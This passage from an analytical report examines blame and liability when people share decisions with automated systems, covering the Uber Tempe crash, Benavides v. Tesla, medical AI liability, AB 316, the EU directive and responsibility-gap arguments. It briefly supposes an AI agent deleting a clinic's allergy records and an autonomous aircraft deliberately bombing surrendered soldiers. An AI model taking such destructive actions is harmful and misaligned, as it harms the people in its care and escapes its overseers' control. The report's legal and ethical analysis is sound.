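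That estimate is probably cautious. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB allowed roughly 2.1 seconds for the car to brake to a stop. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. From 44 mph, with the braking force the police measured, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which it would otherwise have covered in 1.1 seconds. An operator could therefore have begun braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Vasquez looked up at about the moment when even instant braking would have been too late to do so.

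While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The recordings did not settle which device Vasquez was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was watching her own phone, but the camera showed the direction of her gaze, not the phone. If her lawyers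 were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber's messages would have been part of the distraction.

### What the company had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

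Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

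Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. A new tablet made it easier to note unusual events, so the company had one person both watch the road and take notes, which let it run more cars. A second operator might have noticed Herzberg or objected to the first operator's phone use.

The remaining safeguard was the inward-facing camera. Supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings, but when they did, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so automation bias was a predictable risk.

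A recorder that met only the minimum in Regulation 157 would have missed nearly all of this. Its log would probably have shown a request to take over, a steering override and a collision, all within about a second. Someone who saw only those entries could conclude that Vasquez was driving when the car hit Herzberg, although she had been driving for only the last fiftieth of a second.

Uber supplied much of the evidence against itself. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's modules and found they matched. Investigators should look for a second source like this whenever a party with an interest in the outcome holds the main log.

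### Cause and criminal guilt

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Most of its findings about the crash concern Uber. The NTSB does not assign blame when it names a probable cause, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

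Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and, according to Jones Day (2019), gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

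At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that without a second employee in the car, such a crash was only a matter of time. Both were right, because she neglected a duty she could perform, and Uber relied on her to perform it after removing the safeguards that would have protected people if she failed. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no trial court weighed the two failures against each other. The first prosecutor gave no reasons for not charging Uber, so it is also unclear whether the evidence was lacking or criminal law did not fit what Uber had done.

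### The moral crumple zone

Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame likewise protects the technology and the organisations behind it, whether by accident or by design.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system had told the valve to close, but when the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

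Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when the nose came down, even though lowering the nose was the right response. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped them.

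These cases only partly support the idea. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called the operators' actions the main reason the accident became serious, but traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the water, and pilots had a standard procedure for unreliable speed readings. An inquiry may name an operator first because that person did make the decisive mistake. Showing that someone was a moral crumple zone requires comparing the blame they received with the control they had.

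By that test, Vasquez was only partly a crumple zone. She had enough time, information and authority to stop the car, unlike an operator in a double bind. But she was the only party convicted of a crime, even though several of Uber's decisions had made the death more likely.

### How people divide blame

Elish's cases cannot show whether people generally blame operators too much. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a primary driver drove and a secondary driver could override the primary driver. The researchers varied whether each driver was a person or a machine.

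In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly intervened. Participants put more blame on the secondary driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, as in Tempe, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. When one driver was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may under-react to faults in automated cars, and that legislators should not leave safety standards to juries.

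Niek Beckers and colleagues reported results closer to Elish's claim in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Their participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Telling a jury that people are poor at supervising machines may therefore not be enough to change its verdict.

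Other experiments have found that people blame the machine more. In two studies published in 2021, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in situations of varying difficulty. Participants blamed both less when the situation was harder, but they blamed the automated cars more overall. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than an equivalent crash caused by its human partner.

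People can blame a machine even when it was not at fault. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 5,171 participants in total, on collisions that were somebody else's fault. Participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver in the same position. They focused on the automated car and were more likely to imagine how it might have avoided the crash.

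These results are compatible because the experiments make different comparisons. Awad and colleagues asked how people divide blame when a human and a machine both fail in one car, while most of the other experiments compared a crash involving a machine with a similar one involving a person. People may expect more of a machine that drives alone and still blame the human when one is at the wheel. If so, operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the arrangements this report calls shared.

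The participants in these experiments all judged short invented stories that told them what had happened. Real juries hear evidence for days and have to decide which account is true. The jury in the Benavides case did hold Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver was also at fault. The experiments are better evidence of people's first reactions than of how juries decide, and first reactions matter when police and journalists choose whom to question.

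### When the person overrode the machine

An investigator who distrusts the phrase "human error" can be too quick to blame the machine. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and local authorities at first reported the same.

The NTSB's preliminary findings in July were different. According to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026), the driver had overridden the software by fully pressing the accelerator. Regulation 157 requires recorders to log such overrides, so investigators can use even a basic log to correct a false first impression.

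The data do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he turned the software on while changing the music and then passed out. Nobody pressed the brake in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla. If he did pass out, he may not be morally responsible even though his foot caused the crash.

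A Tesla executive published the accelerator data within days of the crash, weeks before the NTSB did. The company turned out to be right, but a manufacturer that can read the log first can also choose what to release. Evidence from one crash also doesn't rule out software faults in others. A separate federal agency is investigating crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

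### Questions for an investigator

Investigators should first establish the sequence of events, then what each person could have done, and only then who failed in a duty. If they begin with who was at fault, they tend to look for evidence about the person they already have in mind.

1. Who holds the records, and has someone independent copied them before the system overwrites them? Is there a second source to check them against?
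2. Which functions were active at each moment, and in which software version? Which safeguards were off, and who had switched them off?
3. What did the machine detect, how did it classify it, and what did it do as a result?
4. What did the machine show the operator or ask the operator to do, and when? If nobody saved the screen, can the manufacturer reproduce it with the same software and data?
5. What did the operator do, and what were they looking at? Which parts of the answer come from recordings, and which from the operator's own account?
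6. How much time did the operator have, counted both from the machine's warning and from the moment when an attentive person could have noticed the danger?
7. Did the operator have the authority and the means to act in that time? Would most trained people in the same seat have succeeded?
8. Which earlier decisions made the operator's mistake more likely or its consequences worse? Who made them, and what did those people know about the risk?
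9. What duty did each person and organisation have, and which of them failed in a duty that they were able to carry out?

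## Dividing liability between operator and manufacturer in court

An investigator can stop after establishing what happened and who failed in which duty, but a court must also decide how much each party owes for its failures, often while the operator and the manufacturer blame each other.

### The steps of a claim

Suppose the patient who received too much blood thinner sues both the nurse and the company that made the dosing program. The patient has to prove that the nurse was negligent, meaning that a reasonably careful nurse who saw the same screen would have acted differently. In practice, the hospital would usually pay for the nurse's mistakes.

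The patient can sue the company under strict liability but has to prove that the program was defective. US courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in one unit, so the category rarely fits software, because every copy is the same.

Florida courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For the dosing program, the alternative could be a screen that shows the patient's weight. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District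 of Florida set out both tests in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent Benavides v. Tesla to trial.

The defect must also have caused the injury. If the nurse would have confirmed the dose even with "154 kg" on the screen, the claim about the missing weight fails. The defect must have been a substantial factor in the injury, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one.

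The operator's mistake does not necessarily break this causal link. If the company could foresee that busy nurses would confirm doses without opening the chart, it had a reason to design the screen differently. Courts call this foreseeable misuse, but manufacturers don't have to make their products foolproof.

If both the operator and the manufacturer are liable, the court applies comparative fault, which divides responsibility for a harm among the parties by percentage. Jurors have no formula for setting the percentages. They weigh how badly each party behaved and how much that behavior contributed to the harm, and they seldom explain the result. Unlike Douer and Meyer's figures, the percentages are therefore not measurements of influence.

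After a court divides fault by percentage, another rule determines how much each party can be made to pay. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from one party, which then has to recover the other's share itself. Suppose a court assigns 70% of a $10 million loss to an operator with no money or insurance and 30% to the manufacturer. The victim receives $3 million under several liability but can collect the full $10 million from the manufacturer under joint and several liability.

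### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, so he was still the driver and had to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and drove past a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

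McGee admitted nearly everything a plaintiff would need to prove against him. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later testified that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet (11 seconds at 62 mph), that nothing had prevented him from stopping, and that he knew it was his job to notice stop signs.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert, which was of little use because McGee was looking at the floor.

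An audible warning might have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, whose 2006 paper introduced the moral buffer, was an expert witness for the plaintiffs. She found that the car had detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. Tesla's own reconstruction put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign. The car would have taken 3.7 seconds to cover those 103 metres, and a hard stop from 62 mph takes roughly 55 metres. A loud alert would therefore have given McGee about 1.7 seconds to look up and begin braking. Even if he had reacted more slowly, he would probably have hit the Tahoe at a lower speed.

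Tesla replied that it had designed the warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked vehicle. The parties also disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic braking.

### Twenty-three lockouts

Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. After three warnings, it locked the driver out for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a "strikeout". But drivers could end the lockout by putting the car into Park and then back into Drive.

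McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, about one for every 100-mile commute. On average, he was using Autopilot again two and a half minutes later. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another.

These records count against both McGee and Tesla. They show that McGee had ignored warnings for months, which makes him more at fault than a single lapse would. They also show that Tesla's system had repeatedly recorded his inattention, yet the company neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

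The plaintiffs' other expert, crash investigator Alan Moore, argued that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash, because either Autopilot would have been unavailable that evening or the threat of losing it would have made McGee more careful. Tesla objected that nobody could know when the strikeouts would have occurred under a different rule. Bloom found this objection persuasive but left the question to the jury, and noted that Tesla itself had since introduced a week-long suspension.

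### What Cummings said about the design

Cummings argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot within its operational design domain. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had cross traffic and pedestrians and no central divider. The car could identify the type of road from its location, but Tesla let drivers use Autosteer there. General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable highways, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after investigating a fatal crash in 2016.

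Tesla answered that General Motors needed stricter limits because GM's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also pointed out that SAE's guidance leaves Level 2 drivers to decide where to use a feature. This is a reasonable argument about role responsibility, but Tesla had not left every such decision to the driver, because Autosteer would not engage if a door was open or the seat belt was unfastened.

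Cummings's other main criticism was that the car monitored the driver through a sensor in the steering wheel, when a camera watching his face would have noticed that he was distracted. McGee's hands were on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so the sensor detected nothing wrong while he searched the floor for his phone. Tesla argued that this made complaints about slow hands-off warnings irrelevant, but Bloom thought it illustrated Cummings's point.

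Cummings's evidence was weaker on what McGee would have done in a different car. She conceded that he might have been distracted without Autopilot and that claiming otherwise would be speculative. She also had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small but could still mean many people on the road.

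### Why the driver's fault did not end the case

Tesla asked Bloom to rule before trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. At that stage, she had to interpret disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so her order shows only what a reasonable jury could find.

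Bloom relied partly on the difference between knowing one's duty and knowing a machine's limits. McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who answers for the voyage but believes the first mate can steer safely. The captain still has a duty to keep watch, but may neglect it because of what someone has led him to believe about the mate.

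The claim that Tesla's warnings were inadequate survived even though McGee had never read the manual, which contained pages of clear warnings. In Florida, not reading the manual normally defeats such a claim. But the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings said it was hard to find. If the jury agreed, Tesla might be to blame for McGee not having read it. The messages that appeared when a driver switched on Autosteer didn't defeat the claim either. Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning that failing to do so could kill someone.

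The plaintiffs lost on other points. Bloom dismissed their claim of a manufacturing defect because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She also dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. She barred Moore from testifying about driver training and unfinished "beta" software because he hadn't explained how either had made a crash more likely.

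### From percentages to dollars

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Tesla (2025). Together, these come to $129 million.

| | Total loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
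| Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in such cases, so Tesla owed only its own share of these losses. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. If he paid less than $86.4 million, as is likely for a private individual, the plaintiffs cannot recover the difference from Tesla.

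The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victims. Tesla owes all of it, so its total is about $243 million even though it was only one-third responsible. In Florida, a carmaker has to pay punitive damages over a vehicle's design only if it showed reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB had recommended, but did not.

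The result would have been very different if McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states, because they bar claims by people who were mostly to blame for their own injuries. The driver's fault does not bar a bystander's claim, so the same defect can cost a manufacturer tens of millions of dollars in one crash and nothing in another.

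### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla's main argument is that McGee's recklessness caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla said that no car in 2019 would have stopped for a driver who was pressing the accelerator. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, so this is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked. But it doesn't answer the claim about unsuitable roads, because General Motors was already restricting where its drivers could use a similar feature.

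Business groups supporting Tesla make a broader argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They fear that a company that adds one safety feature will become liable for not adding others, and that companies will respond by offering fewer. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. That risk is a good reason to be careful about automatic braking, but it is less relevant to a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. A verdict like this one could equally encourage companies to install such cameras.

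The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The hardest part of their case to defend is probably the link between the design and McGee's behaviour, because he could have dropped his phone in any car. But without Autosteer, a driver who looks away from the road for several seconds at 62 mph risks drifting out of the lane, and most drivers know it. Although no experiment proves it, a jury could reasonably infer that McGee reached for the phone because the car was steering.

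The size of the award is a separate dispute. Florida caps most punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says the cap should be based on its own $42.6 million share. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would leave the award untouched. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its compensatory share. These are the sums Tesla would owe under the various positions it took after the trial:

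| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages, and total losses reduced to $69 million | $22.8 million | None | $22.8 million |
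| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla over Autopilot, holding in Tesla v. Banner that the features were state of the art and met industry standards. Judge Bloom distinguished that case because its record contained less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have changed. Tesla considers the two records materially identical.

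The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. In the most recent filing, on 9 November, Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Those settlements may influence how companies design cars as much as the appeal does, but they set no precedent.

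### A trial that Tesla won

In October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, found for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. In 2019, a Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire, killing the driver, Micah Lee, and injuring his two passengers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says Tesla won because Lee had been drinking.

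The plaintiffs' legal theory probably mattered too. They argued that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered the car off the road, while Tesla disputed that it was even switched on. The jury found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. In Benavides, everyone agreed that at least part of Autopilot was on, and the plaintiffs did not need to prove a malfunction. They could accept that the steering and monitoring had worked as Tesla intended and argue that the design itself was defective. For an injured person who can't reconstruct what software did in a few seconds, it may be easier to prove that a design invites inattention than that the software malfunctioned.

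### When a doctor follows or rejects the machine

Unlike McGee, who had no good reason to keep looking at the floor, a doctor who disagrees with an AI often has a good reason. The doctor may be sued for following the AI's advice or for rejecting it. Either way, a US court compares the doctor with a reasonably competent colleague in the same field.

In a 2019 article, the legal scholars W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that the medical standard of care encourages doctors to ignore an AI's most valuable advice. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is generally safe from liability, even if an AI correctly recommended something else, while one who follows unusual advice and harms the patient may be liable. Doctors therefore face the least legal risk when they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

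In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested whether ordinary people judge doctors this way. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a case in which treatment harmed a patient. In each version, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow non-standard advice than Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis suggests. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and may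 even encourage them to use it.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a narrower question in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They told 1,334 participants about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and whom the patient was suing. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI and what it had found. These are the shares of participants who sided with the patient:

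| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI detected it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct alert left the radiologist considerably worse off than having no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave little or no protection, since the small differences from the "no AI" version could be due to chance. Like Tobia and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues found that disagreeing with the machine increases doctors' legal risk.

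The obvious way for radiologists to protect themselves from lawsuits is to order another test whenever the AI raises an alert. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half of its alerts are wrong. A radiologist who never overrules it will send 50 healthy people for further tests, some of which carry risks. The hospital will record a high rate of agreement between doctor and machine, but the doctor will have agreed out of fear of being sued rather than from reading the scans, and the record will look the same as one produced by automation bias.

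Information about the AI's errors can reduce this pressure. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants that it was wrong in only 1% of the scans it cleared lowered the share from 50% to 34%. The effects were much smaller in the cancer case. If a hospital keeps reliable error rates for its own patients, a doctor can therefore consult them before overruling an alert and show them to a jury.

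Both experiments tested how people judged a doctor, so they don't show how a jury would divide fault between the doctor and the AI's manufacturer. Participants read short descriptions, without expert witnesses or other jurors. Bernstein and colleagues tested only cases of missed disease. A patient who had an unnecessary operation because a radiologist trusted a false alert might get just as much sympathy. If so, deferring to the AI would protect the radiologist less than it appears to.

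### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to operators as well as manufacturers, so the freelance programmer whose agent deleted a clinic's allergy records could not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

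AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable or settle how fault is divided. The patient would still have to prove that the programmer was negligent, for instance in giving the agent access to the live database without making a backup. The programmer could dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or present evidence that the vendor or the clinic was at fault.

The law's effect may be modest, because a good lawyer can often reword the forbidden argument as a permitted one. Instead of claiming that the agent did it by itself, the lawyer can claim that no careful programmer would have expected the agent to do it. But a court can test that claim against the vendor's documentation and earlier incidents. The law would have changed little in Benavides, where each side blamed people and their designs and nobody claimed that Autopilot had acted as an independent agent.

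### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products that went on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical cars that reach the market a week apart may fall under different rules.

The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from its later updates, or from its failure to provide updates needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. This might include a hospital that retrains a dosing program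 on its own records.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court will be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

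In the hospital example, the patient could show that the recommended dose was more than twice the correct one and ask for the program's logs. If the company refused, the court would presume that the program was defective. This presumption should also help German motor insurers who pay victims first and then struggle to prove that a carmaker's software was at fault.

Unlike Florida law, the directive requires the manufacturer to compensate the victim in full when a defective product and another person's mistake both contribute to an injury. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of that compensation from the other person under national law. With the percentages from Benavides, a European manufacturer would owe the victims 100% of their losses instead of 33%, though European courts would almost certainly value the losses far lower, and the directive provides no punitive damages. The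 operator's carelessness reduces what the manufacturer owes only if the operator is also the injured person. A driver in McGee's position who sued over his own injuries could lose some or all of his compensation.

Claims against operators remain a matter for national law, and victims usually have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. Courts would have presumed that a breach of a duty of care caused an AI's behaviour if the victim proved the breach and proved that it had probably influenced that behaviour. The directive would have covered hospitals and other organisations that use AI, as well as manufacturers. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

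Even that directive would have left out many shared decisions. The Commission said in the proposal that the directive did not need to cover cases where an AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, because a victim could trace the harm to that person's act. It would not have covered a case where a nurse read the wrong dose from a screen and set the pump by hand, even if the screen showed little sign of the mistake.

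## Judging moral blame when no one had full control

A court can order a manufacturer to pay for a defective program without finding that anyone deserves blame. Moral blame requires more, because it is a judgement about a person and not just about a loss. Someone who shared a decision with a machine may have had too little influence over the result, or known too little about it, to deserve blame.

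### Control and knowledge

Control and knowledge, the usual conditions for blame, go back to Aristotle. But according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, lacking them does not excuse someone who lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure.

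When people share a decision with a machine, one person may have the control and another the knowledge. Suppose a hospital uses a program that keeps learning from the hospital's records to recommend which patients can leave intensive care for an ordinary ward. For years, nurses gave portable monitors only to patients who were recovering, so the program learned that patients with these monitors usually do well. Then the hospital bought portable monitors for every bed, and the program began recommending moves for people who were still too ill. A doctor reads one such patient's chart, sees nothing alarming and approves the move, and the patient dies that night.

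Suppose also that nobody was careless, so a competent colleague in any of these jobs would have done the same.

| Person | Controlled | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How the program learns | What it had learned in this hospital |
| Purchasing manager | Which monitors the hospital bought | That the program treated them as a sign of recovery |
| Medical director | Whether the ward used the program | Which recommendations would be wrong |
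| Doctor | Whether this patient moved | Why the program recommended the move |

A doctor who weighs the evidence alone can explain the decision afterwards, but one who uses an opaque diagnostic program has the final say without seeing the reason for its recommendation. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes how this can undermine knowledge and control, the two conditions for blame, at once. A doctor who doesn't know how a program reached a diagnosis may also be unable to prevent or correct its mistakes.

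### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. But no manual can describe what a machine will do after months of learning from its surroundings. The argument runs as follows:

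1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so nobody can predict everything it will do.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore lack enough control over some of its actions.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
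5. Therefore, some machines will do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if the engineers did their work perfectly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but not that this executive will get a lift.

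The argument is weaker for a program whose settings stay fixed after its release, because engineers can test the same version that customers will use. Such a program may still be too opaque for anyone to predict its rarer errors. The intensive-care program keeps learning while in use, so it fits premise 2.

Matthias also considers having a human expert verify and take responsibility for the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He dismisses this because the program was meant for places with no expert. His argument therefore applies to shared decisions only when the person checking the machine can't do so effectively. According to Matthias, this happens when the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast to follow. The doctor in intensive care has a milder version of the first problem.

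### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one here:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
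2. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices, because they could neither predict nor control them.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to deploy the weapon does not determine which targets it chooses.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

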